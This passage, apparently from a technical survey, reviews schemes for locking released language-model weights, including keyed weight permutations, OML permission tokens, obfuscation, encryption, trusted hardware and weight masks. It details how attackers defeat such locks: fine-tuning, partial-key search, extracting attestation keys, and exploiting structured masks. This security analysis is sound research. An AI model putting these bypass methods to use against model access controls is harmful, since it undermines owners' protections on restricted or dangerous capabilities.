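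Tang and colleagues put the key in the prompt. El Feghali and colleagues consider this weak, because an attacker can fine-tune such a model to show the locked behaviour without learning the key. Their *Tiered Language Models* (June 2026) instead uses the key to rearrange the weights. Anyone who loads the file gets the public arrangement. The key is a list of swaps affecting about 5% of the weights, and making these swaps produces a second model from the same weights.

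Each swap exchanges either two *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another, or two neurons. The incoming and outgoing weights of each head or neuron move with it. Swapping two neurons within a layer in this way would not change the output, so every swap is between different layers.

The model has to learn both arrangements of its weights from the start, so this lock can't be added to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen3, an ordinary model with eight billion weights, its score on a standard multiple-choice exam dropped from 74.7% to 50.8%.

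### Training both arrangements

In the first stage, the developer chooses a random key and trains the model on public text in both arrangements. Call the weights that the key moves S, and all the others R. At each step, the program measures the prediction error of the public arrangement, E_pub, and of the keyed arrangement, E_key. Training then adjusts the two groups differently:

- S follows the gradient of E_key only.
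- R follows the gradient of ½E_pub + ½E_key.

A gradient shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. Since the public arrangement has no influence over S, it can improve only by relying on R, so later changes to S will harm its performance less.

The second stage adds the private ability. The developer freezes R, puts the model in its keyed arrangement, and trains S on private data. The public arrangement still contains those weights, in different places, so private training could still damage it or teach it something. To prevent this, the developer adds a penalty:

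total error = private error + β × KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the public model predicts exactly what it did before the private training. El Feghali and colleagues set β to 0.1. A smaller β lets the keyed model learn the private material better, but the models' behaviour on public text changes more.

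The experiments used models with 180 million and 650 million weights, trained mostly on English. Private training on Spanish steadily improved the larger model's predictions of Spanish in its keyed arrangement but not in its public one. Training on instructions raised the keyed model's win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatically judged test of following instructions, from about 50% to over 85%. The public model's rate was about 15%. A smaller model learned German, Turkish and Spanish behind three separate keys, and each higher tier also included the languages of the tiers below.

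### Key size and training cost

If the model has N interchangeable units and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!)

With four units and two swaps, there are three possible keys. El Feghali and colleagues apply this count separately to heads and neurons, and estimate that the shortest possible encoding of a key would take 5.85 KiB for the smaller model and 12.71 KiB for the larger one. The key files they actually use are bigger. A LoRA adapter that learned Spanish about as well as the smaller model would take 3 MiB, about 560 times the estimated size of that model's key.

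This comparison assumes that the owner must send the adapter over a secure channel. The owner could instead encrypt the adapter with AES and publish it next to the model. The secret would then be a 16-byte key, and someone with only the files would have to break AES to learn anything about the private ability beyond the adapter's size. In a Tiered Language Model, the private knowledge is in the public file, unencrypted and just out of order. El Feghali and colleagues give other reasons for avoiding adapters: one set of weights is easier to serve to many users, and researchers can't study weights that the owner hides. Those are real advantages, but the owner gives up a much stronger security argument to get them.

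The main experiments ran both arrangements at every training step, which roughly doubles the computation. In separate runs with the smaller model, training the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps added about 5% to the computation and worked nearly as well. The tiered model also needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary one to predict public text equally well. Applying the key to a finished model takes a few milliseconds or less at these sizes.

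### Four hundred invented people

To test whether private knowledge leaks, El Feghali and colleagues invented 400 people, each with an age, a unique profession and hobby, and a unique salary that wasn't a round number. The smaller model learned all 400 biographies perfectly in its keyed arrangement but recalled none in its public one.

They then tried three attacks on the released weights. In the first, the attacker has half the biographies and fine-tunes the public model on them, hoping it will then recall the other half. For comparison, two models that had never seen any biographies got the same training. All three learned the first half at about the same speed, and none recalled any facts from the second half, even after 100 passes through the data.

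In the second attack, part of the key has leaked. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps, from 5% to 100%, and repeated each test 100 times. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was applied, then rose steeply. They compare this behaviour to that of "a cryptographic secret".

The resemblance is limited. A cipher is secure because an attacker can't tell when a key is nearly correct. A sharp threshold doesn't provide that security, since an attacker who knows 90% of a 128-bit AES key can find the remaining 13 bits in about 8,000 tries. El Feghali and colleagues measured how many answers, and how many tokens within them, the model got right. Both counts can stay at zero while the model gradually assigns more probability to the right answer. If each correct swap raises that probability even slightly, an attacker who knows a few of the biographies could use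 them to find the swaps one at a time, and the reported results don't rule out such an attack.

The third attack is to look for the weights that the key moves. After private training, the affected neurons tend to have smaller weights than their neighbours. The researchers told an attacker how many units to pick, and it picked the smallest. It found 54.2% of the keyed units, and the same share of its picks were correct, so its F1 score was also 54.2%. Knowing the likely units shortens the search for the key but doesn't reveal which unit swaps with which. El Feghali and colleagues list the smaller weights as a limitation, along with the lack of a cryptographic proof and of tests against attackers who search for the permutation systematically.

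### Facts and skills

The biographies are a good test because knowing that one invented person is a doctor who earns $83,472 doesn't help a model guess what another earns. If the attacked model had recalled facts from the missing half, they could only have come from the locked weights. It recalled none, which is good evidence that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't recover isolated facts, at least in a model with 180 million weights.

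Skills are different because an attacker can teach them to the model again. Spanish text is easy to find, and so is the public set of instructions that El Feghali and colleagues used as private data. An ordinary model of the same size, fine-tuned on the same Spanish text, predicted Spanish about as well as the keyed model did. The smaller model's private training in Spanish took about two and a half hours on eight H100 chips. An attacker could probably give the public model the same ability with a similar amount of compute, without breaking the lock.

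For the same reason, the comparison with password-locked models is less favourable than it looks. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their result of zero with earlier experiments in which a modest amount of private data was enough to unlock a model that had its key in the prompt. But those experiments locked capabilities, and a few examples can show a model how to perform a task, whereas two hundred biographies can't show it the facts in another two hundred.

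Dangerous knowledge probably lies somewhere in between. Some of virology consists of particular facts that an attacker might not find elsewhere, but much of it is connected to published science, and a capable model could infer part of the rest. A lock on such material would be useful if the attacker had to collect scarce data and pay for the training, but much less useful if the locked weights gave the attacker a head start. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the public arrangement of a model that has secretly learned Spanish, doing the same with a model that hasn't, and checking whether the first needs less Spanish text to reach the same level. El Feghali and colleagues ran this comparison only with the biographies.

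## The case for cryptographic security

The main evidence for the locks built into stored weights is that most of the attacks their designers tried have failed. Yang and colleagues rightly want stronger evidence. A model that answers 90% of a sample of exam questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions of the same kind, but failed attacks don't generalize in this way, because the next attacker can choose a different attack.

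Attackers also have longer to break the lock on a model that people can download. A company that runs K-OTG on its own server can replace the lock as soon as someone breaks it, but it can't recall a file people have already downloaded. The lock on that file has to withstand every attack anyone invents for as long as the model is valuable or dangerous. Yang and colleagues add that owners can't easily combine two release schemes to reduce this risk, or switch to a new scheme once the old one fails.

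A proof doesn't remove the risk, but it lets the owner rely on the difficulty of a well-studied public problem instead of the strength of one particular lock. A large quantum computer could still solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, for example, and anyone who had kept an ElGamal-encrypted file could then read it. But cryptographers recognized that threat decades ago and have designed replacements, whereas the owner of an unproved lock may get no warning.

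### Release schemes as games

Before writing their games for released weights, Yang and colleagues describe any release scheme by five algorithms:

- *Train* turns a dataset into the original weights, W.
- *Run* computes the output of W on an input.
- *KGen* generates a secret key for the owner and a public key for users. Both can be empty, since some schemes have no keys.
- *Release* uses the secret key to turn W into the released weights, W′.
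- *Run′* computes the output of W′ on an input, using the public key.

A scheme is correct if Run′ gives the same output as Run. Some randomness is normal when a model runs, so "the same" means within a distance too small to matter in practice.

They then define three games. In each, the challenger trains a model, generates the keys and gives the attacker the public key and W′.

- **Weight recovery:** the attacker wins by producing weights that are the same as W, again within a small distance.
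- **Efficient inference:** this game is for schemes that deliberately make the released model slow. The attacker also receives an input, and wins by finding the right output with less computation than Run′ needs.
- **Weight indistinguishability:** the attacker receives two different sets of original weights, W₀ and W₁, which come from the same training data. The challenger made W′ from one of them, and the attacker wins by working out which.

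As with ciphers, a scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible advantage. In the first two games, the advantage is the probability of winning. In the third game, it is measured as in the encryption game.

### Why weight recovery is the weakest goal

Preventing weight recovery may sound like the obvious goal, but an attacker only needs a model that works.

Suppose an owner shuffles the 4,096 neurons in one layer, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. The network still computes the same outputs. Because training starts from random numbers, no neuron belongs in any particular place, so the file contains no clue to the original order. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power has only one chance in 4,096! (4,096 factorial) of restoring it. The owner could prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that this scheme prevents weight recovery,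 but everyone with the file could still run the full model at full speed.

Yang and colleagues agree that this goal is too weak to be a useful standard of real-world security. They instead use it to show that schemes that fail to meet it are blatantly insecure, as they did when they recovered the weights hidden by TaylorMLP.

They also prove that security in either of the other games implies security against weight recovery. Both proofs are reductions that start from an attacker A who can recover the weights:

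- To win the efficient inference game, a player uses A to recover W and then computes Run on the given input. Since the scheme is correct, this gives the right output whenever A succeeds.
- To win the indistinguishability game, a player uses A to recover the weights from W′ and compares them with W₀. If they match, the player answers 0, and otherwise 1. If A succeeds with probability p, this answer is right with probability p when W′ came from W₀, and almost always when it came from W₁. The player is right with probability (1 + p)/2 overall, which is an advantage of p.

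So if nobody can win one of the harder games, nobody can recover the weights. The converse is false. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes speed up a released model without the original weights, by storing the released weights with fewer bits.

The reduction for efficient inference depends on the strong condition that recovering the weights and running them once together take much less time than a single run of the slowed model. An attack that takes several minutes would probably not meet this condition, even though the attacker could soon make up the time over many queries. A game with many inputs would solve this problem.

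### Two gaps in the games

The indistinguishability game has a more serious flaw. In the encryption game, the adversary can't decrypt the message, but here the adversary has everything needed to run W′. It can give the same input to W₀, W₁ and W′ and see which of the originals W′ agrees with. Two separately trained models will almost certainly disagree on some input, so this attack defeats every correct scheme. Yang and colleagues limit the adversary's computation, but to block this attack the limit would have to be too low to run W′ even once, and real attackers can run the model they downloaded.

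The attack would fail if W₀ and W₁ had to give the same outputs. With that change, the goal would be close to indistinguishability obfuscation.

The other gap is that none of the three games covers an attacker who lacks the key and wants good output. All three give the attacker whatever an ordinary user needs to run the released model, so the attacker they cover is a customer who wants more than the licence allows. A lock meant to make a model useless without its key needs a different definition of security.

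### A permission for every query

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) offers such a definition. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. Anyone can download the model, but the owner can charge for each use and refuse uses that break the rules. To run the model on an input x, the user sends the owner a short code computed from x. If the owner approves, they use a secret key to compute a permission token for that input. The model should give good output only when it receives both x and the matching token.

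The secret key therefore never leaves the owner, and a leaked token works for only one input. The drawback is that customers must contact the owner for every query, although the code can hide what they ask.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker has the complete file, can study and change it, and can get N authorized answers. They set two requirements:

- **Model extraction resistance:** the attacker builds a stand-alone model. The challenger then draws a new input at random, and the attacker wins if the stand-alone model's answer is close enough to the original's.
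- **Permission forgery resistance:** the challenger reveals a new input, and the attacker wins by producing a token that makes the locked model answer it well.

The extraction game reflects attackers' goals better than weight recovery does, because an attacker wins by producing any working surrogate. However, a competent public model would already give acceptable answers to many easy inputs, so no lock can make the chance of winning negligible. The definition would need to measure how much better an attacker does with the locked file than without it.

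A digital signature shows why the requirements are hard to meet. The owner could sign each approved input and wrap the model in a program that checks the signature first. Forging the signature would be infeasible, but an attacker could bypass the check, as with an ordinary licence key. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check must be so entangled with the model that removing it would ruin the model.

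They also prove that no such lock can stop an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers from copying the model. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can ask about every one and keep the answers in a table. Otherwise, the attacker can train a new model on enough answers to match the original as closely as they like.

For a limited number of answers, they give a formula. Let d be the model's pseudo-dimension, a measure of how complicated its behaviour can be. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, an attacker can get the average squared error down to ε from about

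N = C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

authorized answers, where C is a constant. An owner who wants to prevent this must therefore approve fewer queries.

This formula is of limited help to the owner. If d is a billion and ε is 0.01, it gives 10 trillion answers, even before multiplying by C. That many answers are enough to copy the model, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. An attacker who starts from a good public model may need far fewer, so staying below the limit doesn't make the owner safe. The formula also ignores how much computation the attacker needs to find the best-fitting model.

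### Perfect obfuscation is impossible

Ordinary encryption comes with a proof of security against an attacker who has the encrypted file but not the key. It is harder to protect a program from an attacker who owns the device it runs on, since they have a working copy and want to take it apart. Obfuscation is the cryptographic approach to this problem.

Ideal obfuscation would make a program a *virtual black box*, meaning that anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the obfuscated program, they could also compute by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. A device-owning attacker would then have no advantage over a prompt-only attacker. But Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001) that no method can do this for every program.

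The idea of the proof is to make a program that reveals something when it is given a program as its input. Choose two long random strings, a and b, and write two programs:

- C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 for every other input.
- D takes a program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Otherwise, it outputs 0.

Someone who has both programs can give C to D, and D will output 1. This works however thoroughly the owner has scrambled the programs, because scrambling doesn't change what they do. If the person instead has Z, a program that always outputs 0, and gives it to D, D will output 0. Anyone with the code can therefore tell whether they have C or Z.

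Someone with the code can tell C from Z, but someone with only black-box access, who can send inputs to the programs but not read them, can't. C and Z differ only on the input a, and if a is 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. D doesn't help either, because this person has no copy of C to give it, and can't write a program that outputs b on a without knowing the two strings.

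The full proof combines C and D into one program and handles the case where the scrambled code of C is too long for D to accept as input. In the final version, an attacker can recover the original program's entire source code from any program that computes the same function.

Barak and colleagues show that their result still holds if the obfuscated program only has to be right with high probability on each input. Under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, it also holds for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. These circuits are closely related to neural networks, since each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by arguing that neural networks are simpler than other programs.

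However, Barak and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't show that any actual language model is impossible to obfuscate. They describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether some useful class of programs can be obfuscated. A designer who claims that language models belong to such a class would need to prove it.

### A weaker kind of obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also suggested looking for weaker definitions, and indistinguishability obfuscation became the most important of them. Its guarantee applies only to pairs of programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input. The argument about C and Z doesn't rule out this kind of obfuscation, because C and Z give different outputs on the input a.

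This promise doesn't guarantee that anything stays secret. An obfuscator with unlimited time could replace every program with the alphabetically first program that has the same size and outputs. It would satisfy the definition perfectly, because any two programs with the same size and outputs would become identical. But if the replacement program happened to contain the secret in readable form, anyone could read it.

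Cheng and colleagues claim that indistinguishability obfuscation would still be enough to meet both of their requirements. Their construction reuses the signature check. The program outputs the model's answer if the token is a valid signature and useless noise otherwise, and the owner then obfuscates the whole program.

The proof of forgery resistance is convincing. A token that unlocked a new input would be a forged signature, so any successful attacker could break the signature scheme.

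The argument for extraction resistance has a gap. Cheng and colleagues compare the plain program with a version in which the check and the model are intertwined. They argue that if an attacker could strip the check from the obfuscated plain version, the same method would work on the obfuscated intertwined version, which would contradict indistinguishability. There would be no contradiction, because a method that works equally well on both versions doesn't distinguish them.

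The definition does support a weaker conclusion. If some other program of the same size gives the same outputs and hides the model, then the obfuscated signature-checking program hides it too. Obfuscating the other program can't reveal anything new, since an attacker who had it could run the obfuscator too. No efficient attacker can distinguish the two obfuscated programs, so both must hide the model. However, there is no proof that such a model-hiding program exists.

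Nobody can use this construction yet. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to base indistinguishability obfuscation on well-founded assumptions, so the main obstacle is now the amount of computation it requires. Cheng and colleagues present the construction as a theoretical reference point and don't recommend building it.

### Computing on hidden numbers

Homomorphic encryption already works on real language models. ElGamal encryption is a simple example. If a server multiplies the matching parts of two ElGamal ciphertexts, it gets a valid encryption of the product of the two messages, even though it can't read either of them. A fully homomorphic scheme also allows addition, so the server can multiply encrypted numbers by matrices. It usually has to approximate other functions with polynomials.

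This takes a lot of memory as well as time. In *Cachemir*, one ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers, and the paper's security settings imply that a ciphertext can be as large as about 29 MB. The same numbers would take 64 KB unencrypted, at two bytes each.

Encrypted processing is quickly getting faster, though. Fan and colleagues' system processed a 128-token prompt 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, THOR, and You and colleagues' system was nearly four times faster again on a similar prompt. Without encryption, the same H100 chip can process such a prompt in less than a tenth of a second, so encrypted processing is still slower by a factor of about a thousand or more. Generating encrypted text still takes more than a minute per token.

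In *multi-party computation*, two or more parties split each secret number into random-looking shares and calculate with those. For example, if they use only remainders after division by 100, an owner could split the weight 7 into 63 and 44, which add up to 107 and so leave a remainder of 7. Either share alone could belong to any weight, so it reveals nothing about the weight.

To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares, but to multiply them, the parties must exchange messages. If the weight is w₁ + w₂ and the input is x₁ + x₂, their product includes w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, and neither party has both of the numbers in either term. A language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. PUMA, a protocol that *FESC* (2026) cites among earlier work on private inference, takes about five minutes to produce one token from a Llama model with seven billion weights.

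### Whom these methods protect

Much of this research aims to protect users' prompts, which doesn't necessarily help an owner who wants to lock a model. The table compares what each method would do if it were fast enough.

| Method | Hides the prompt from the owner | Hides the weights from whoever runs the model | Works without contacting the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption of the prompt | Yes | No | No |
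| Homomorphic encryption of the weights, as in OML | No | Yes | No |
| Multi-party computation between owner and customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual black-box obfuscation | Yes | Yes, but impossible for programs in general | Yes |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes |

When homomorphic encryption covers only the prompt, as it usually does, a thief who breaks into the owner's server gets the whole model.

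Cheng and colleagues reverse this arrangement. The owner encrypts the weights and publishes them, the customer runs the encrypted model, and only the owner can decrypt the answer. They estimate that this would often be 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than running the model normally. Customers also lose much of the privacy they expect from running a model themselves, because the detailed version of the scheme requires them to upload their prompts for encryption.

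This design also has a security problem. A customer could send the owner some of the encrypted weights in place of an encrypted answer, and the owner would decrypt them. Checking for exact copies wouldn't prevent this, since homomorphic encryption lets the customer disguise a weight by adding a known number to it. The owner would need proof that each ciphertext came from running the model. Cheng and colleagues mention a "usage proof" but treat it as optional.

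Multi-party computation protects both the owner and the customer, but the owner must take part in every calculation. It gives customers a private version of an API, whereas a locked release is meant to let them run the model on their own.

For practical use, Cheng and colleagues fall back on detection. Their working system, OML 1.0, trains secret question-and-answer pairs into the model, and companies that host it put down a deposit. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret answer but has no record of permission for that query, the host loses money. A host that skips authorization for 10% of queries has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 such checks. This may be enough to deter a business from skipping authorization, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using the model without permission.

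### Proofs of narrower claims

Yang and colleagues want designers of future release schemes to provide proofs like those for ciphers and to test the schemes with real attacks. Some locks come with a theorem that meets a much lower standard but is easy to mistake for a proof that the lock is secure.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, promise "provable, computable guarantees" for a lock they presented in 2025. The owner adds a detector neuron that responds strongly to one small patch of pixels, and then replaces the offset b in the output layer with a wrong offset b′. The owner also adds a list of weights c to the output layer, chosen so that

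b′ + s·c = b

where s is the detector's signal when the patch is in the corner of the image. The patch therefore restores the original offset. Without it, the signal is zero and the wrong offset spoils the classification.

The theorems put an upper bound on how often an ordinary image will set off the detector by accident. For example, if 2,000 independent test inputs produce no false alarms, one of the theorems guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most about 4%, and more test data would lower this bound. This is useful for an owner worried about the lock opening by chance.

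But attackers don't choose images at random. In the simplest version of the lock, b′ and c are both in the file, and the only secret missing from it is the number s. Someone who found b′ and c could try different values of s until the model classified a few hundred labelled images correctly. Someone who found the detector could also make their own patch the way the owner did, by adjusting pixels until the detector responds. Sutton and colleagues recommend using several hidden detectors and argue that finding the lock among the other weights is difficult, which may be true, but they haven't proved it.

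Choi's *Secret Coordinates*, a 2026 MIT course report, proves a different kind of narrow result. The released model works normally for everyone, and the key makes it easier to edit. In a simple model with two weight matrices, A and B, the output for an input x is BAx. The owner picks a secret rotation R and publishes RA and BRᵀ. The rotation cancels out, so the outputs don't change, but it mixes the hidden features together.

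Suppose an authorized editor wants to strengthen one of two features and weaken the other. In the original coordinates, this edit is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 and −1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same edit is a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both diagonal entries are zero, so an attacker who can only strengthen or weaken individual features in the released model can't reproduce any of the edit.

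Choi proves that with d features and a random rotation, this attacker can capture on average 2/(d + 2) of the edit, measured by the squares of its entries. For 4,096 features, that is about 0.05%. The theorem requires the diagonal entries to add up to zero, because a rotation can't hide a change that affects all features equally.

The result applies only to attackers who edit one released feature at a time. LoRA doesn't have this restriction, because rotating a matrix doesn't change its rank. An edit to eight of the original features still has rank 8 after the rotation, so an ordinary rank-8 adapter can represent it exactly. Choi acknowledges this and concludes that secret coordinates disrupt locality but leave rank unchanged.

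## The case for relying on trusted hardware

The middle position between practical unusability and cryptographic security combines ordinary encryption with trusted hardware. The owner encrypts the model file with a standard cipher such as AES and releases the key only to a chip that can prove which software it is running. The chip decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and runs the model at close to normal speed. Encryption protects the stored file, but once the weights are decrypted, their security depends on how well the manufacturer built the chip.

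### An encrypted file and a key broker

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a format that many developers use to publish open models. It encrypts each weight matrix with its own random AES key, encrypts those keys with a master key, and stores the encrypted keys in the file. The header, which lists the names and shapes of the matrices, stays readable so that existing software can load the file, and a digital signature protects it from changes.

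The header also contains rules about who may use the model. To open the file, the loading program sends the header and some facts about the machine to a *key broker*, a server that holds the master key. The broker checks the signature and the rules, and returns the master key if both checks pass.

For a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, encryption added 178 KB to the file and increased loading time from 21 to 108 seconds. Most of the delay came from copying data in memory, not from decryption. Once loaded, the model generated about ten tokens per second with or without encryption.

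Zhu and colleagues claim protection only against someone who has the file but no key. After decryption, the program keeps the decrypted weights in ordinary memory to avoid decrypting them again, so a licensed customer who controls the machine can copy them. An owner can also encrypt only some of the matrices. Zhu and colleagues measured how much time this saves, but not how well an attacker could make the model work without the encrypted parts. An owner who does this still needs the kind of tests that support practical unusability.

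A customer could also get around some of the rules by changing the loading program, which checks them on the customer's machine. A modified program could also send the broker false information about the machine, so the broker needs evidence that the customer can't forge.

### Attestation and confidential GPUs

*Attestation* is supposed to provide that evidence. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When a program starts inside the TEE, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with that key. The model's owner checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the approved program, then sends the model key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. A modified program would have a different fingerprint and wouldn't get the model key. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to deliver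 a model to a customer's own device.

A *confidential GPU* extends the protected area to the chip that does most of the computation. Data travels to the GPU encrypted, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory while it computes. In 2025 Google began offering Gemini, a closed model, for customers' own data centres, relying on Nvidia servers with confidential computing.

Attestation fails if an attacker can extract a chip's signing key. TEE.fail, an attack from October 2025, used a device built for less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It extracted secret keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers, including an attestation key. Someone with that key could sign a false report, and the broker would send the model key to a program running in ordinary memory. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, used a $50 device on an older type of memory.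 StackWarp, from January 2026, needed only control of the software that hosts the protected program on an AMD server, with no extra hardware.

Intel and AMD do not design their trusted hardware to prevent physical tampering with the memory. That may be acceptable to a company that rents a cloud server and worries about hackers, but it is a serious gap for an owner who ships a model to customers, because an attacker who owns the device can open the case.

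### Sending the large multiplications to an ordinary GPU

Mao and colleagues point out that most confidential GPUs are built for data centres, not phones and laptops. A consumer device may have a TEE on its main processor, but with little protected memory. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) adds that such a TEE multiplies large matrices much more slowly than a GPU. Mao and colleagues' figures imply that running a whole model inside such a TEE takes more than 20 times as long as running it unprotected.

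Many designs therefore divide the work. The TEE keeps the secrets and does the light operations, while an ordinary GPU does the large matrix multiplications. Since the device's owner can read everything in the GPU's memory, the TEE has to disguise the weights first. It can do this with a *weight mask*, a secret matrix R that it adds to the weight matrix W. Given an input X, the GPU returns

X(W + R) = XW + XR

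and the TEE subtracts XR to get the correct result, XW.

### What a random mask hides

In modular arithmetic, a random mask can hide a weight perfectly. Suppose all calculations use remainders after division by 16, the weight is 5, and the TEE picks the mask 14 at random from the numbers 0 to 15. The weight and mask add up to 19, so the GPU receives the remainder, 3.

Like a single share in multi-party computation, the 3 alone reveals nothing about the weight. Each possible weight produces 3 with exactly one mask (0 with 3, for example, and 12 with 7), and all the masks were equally likely, so more computing power wouldn't help.

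The GPU can still do useful work. For the input 2, it computes 2 × 3 = 6. The TEE then subtracts 2 × 14 = 28, which is 12 modulo 16. This gives 6 − 12 = −6, which is 10 modulo 16, the correct result for 2 × 5. A real system would need a much larger modulus so that correct results don't wrap around.

Neural networks normally use fractions, which are harder than integers to hide by adding a random mask. A number can't be picked uniformly from all real numbers, so the mask has to come from a limited range. If the weight lies between −1 and 1, the mask lies between −10 and 10, and the sum is 10.8, then the weight must be at least 0.8. A wider range leaks less but reduces precision. In the common 16-bit format, numbers just below 1,000 are half a unit apart, so adding a mask of that size to a weight of 0.01 would erase the weight.

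Reusing a mask also leaks information. If the weights 5 and 9 both get the mask 14, the GPU receives 3 and 7, which differ by 4, just as the original weights do. The scheme for image networks in *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) has this flaw. It subtracts the same secret combination of random filters from every filter in a layer, so anyone can subtract one disguised filter from another and get the difference between the originals, apart from a shuffle of their channels.

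### Why the perfect mask is too expensive

Suppose X is one row of 4,096 numbers and W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Computing XW takes 16.8 million multiplications. If the mask R is a full matrix of random numbers, computing XR takes the same number. The TEE would have to do as much work to remove the mask as to compute XW itself, so using the GPU would save no work. The TEE can't compute XR in advance, because X depends on the user's request.

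The TEE has to hide the inputs too. Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, explain that an attacker who sees both the input and the output of a layer can treat its weights as unknowns in a set of linear equations, and solve them after enough queries. Fortunately, an input mask is easier to remove. If the TEE adds a random row s to the input x, the GPU returns

(x + s)W = xW + sW

The TEE can choose s and compute sW before any request arrives. But it needs a new s for each request, and computing each sW takes a full-size multiplication. To reduce this computation, some systems prepare a few random rows and mix them in new proportions for each request. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) identifies this shortcut as a critical weakness.

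### Structured masks

Giving a weight mask a simple structure reduces the computation needed to remove it. The table shows the savings for one row of input and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| Mask | What the TEE does to remove it | Multiplications | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full random matrix | Computes XR | 16.8 million | Nothing, in modular arithmetic |
| Permutation of the columns | Puts the results back in order | 0 | Every weight, in the wrong place |
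| Secret scaling of each column | Rescales each result | 4,096 | The ratios between weights in a column |
| Sparse, with 1% of weights changed | Corrects for the changed weights | 168,000 | The other 99% of the weights |
| Low-rank, with rank 8 | Multiplies by two thin matrices | 65,536 | Everything outside a few directions |

Designers have used all of these. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes permutation as a common choice, with the secret order as the key. Zheng and colleagues list SOTER, which multiplies weights by secret numbers, and ShadowNet, which combines scaling with added noise. NNSplitter's 275 altered weights are in effect a sparse mask. LoREnc subtracts a low-rank matrix from the weights, which is the same as adding a low-rank mask.

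The savings are large, and removing the mask gives the authorized user the correct output apart from rounding errors. But what remains visible is closely related to the original weights, and no one has proved that it is useless to an attacker. Researchers have since broken examples of all four kinds, including ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* attacks ArrowCloak through its low-rank structure.

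### Trapdoored matrices

A better mask would look completely random to the attacker but take the TEE little computation to remove. In *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, Braverman and Newman (2025) define a *trapdoored matrix*, which no efficient algorithm can tell from a random matrix, but which anyone who has its secret description can multiply by quickly. They had in mind a customer with a slow computer who wants a cloud server to multiply private data. A TEE that sends work to a GPU is in much the same position, so the method could also protect weights.

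The construction relies on an assumption called *Learning Parity with Noise* (LPN). Take a public random matrix L with k columns, multiply it by a secret random column of k numbers, and add noise that is zero in most places and random in the rest. According to the assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from a column of random numbers. Many such columns side by side form the mask

R = LM + S

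where M contains the secret columns and S is the sparse noise. R is therefore the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. Neither would be a safe mask alone, but their sum can be hard to tell from random. The TEE removes it by computing (XL)M + XS, so it never has to multiply by the full matrix R.

The rank can't be too low. Suppose k is 8 and 1% of the entries contain noise. An attacker who picks eight entries from one column has a 92% chance that none of them is noisy. They can then solve eight equations for the secret column and check the answer against the remaining entries. With k at 1,024 and 5% noise, the chance of picking 1,024 clean entries is about 1 in 6 × 10²², so this particular attack is infeasible. But the TEE would then need about 9.2 million multiplications to remove the mask, more than half the number needed to compute XW itself.

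Braverman and Newman reduce the customer's work by building the mask in several stages with smaller and smaller matrices, and by sending more of the computation to the server. For an n × n matrix, the customer's work then grows in proportion to n¹⁺ᵋ, for some ε below 1, instead of n². The proof is a reduction like the one for ElGamal, showing that anyone who could tell the masked data from random numbers could also solve the LPN problem. It applies to modular arithmetic, but they note a fairly efficient way to convert ordinary fractions.

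In *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026) report that researchers have since applied trapdoored matrices to private inference and to searching a database without revealing the query, but that the LPN versions still have significant overhead. They study a simpler candidate, which starts with the identity matrix and repeatedly adds a random multiple of one random row to another. The list of these steps is the secret. To multiply a vector by the matrix, the TEE applies the same steps to the vector, using two operations per step.

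After roughly n² steps, the matrix is almost perfectly random, but by then there is no saving. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that after about n(log n)² steps, no efficient algorithm can tell the matrix from a random one. For n = 4,096, that is around 280,000 steps times an unknown constant. They prove only that any small set of entries soon looks random, which rules out attacks that read only those entries. Even this proof requires a modulus with more than 700 million digits when n is 4,096. They conjecture that the result also holds for moduli of practical size, but for now this faster mask, like the structured ones, has some evidence for its security and no proof.

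### What SLIP proves

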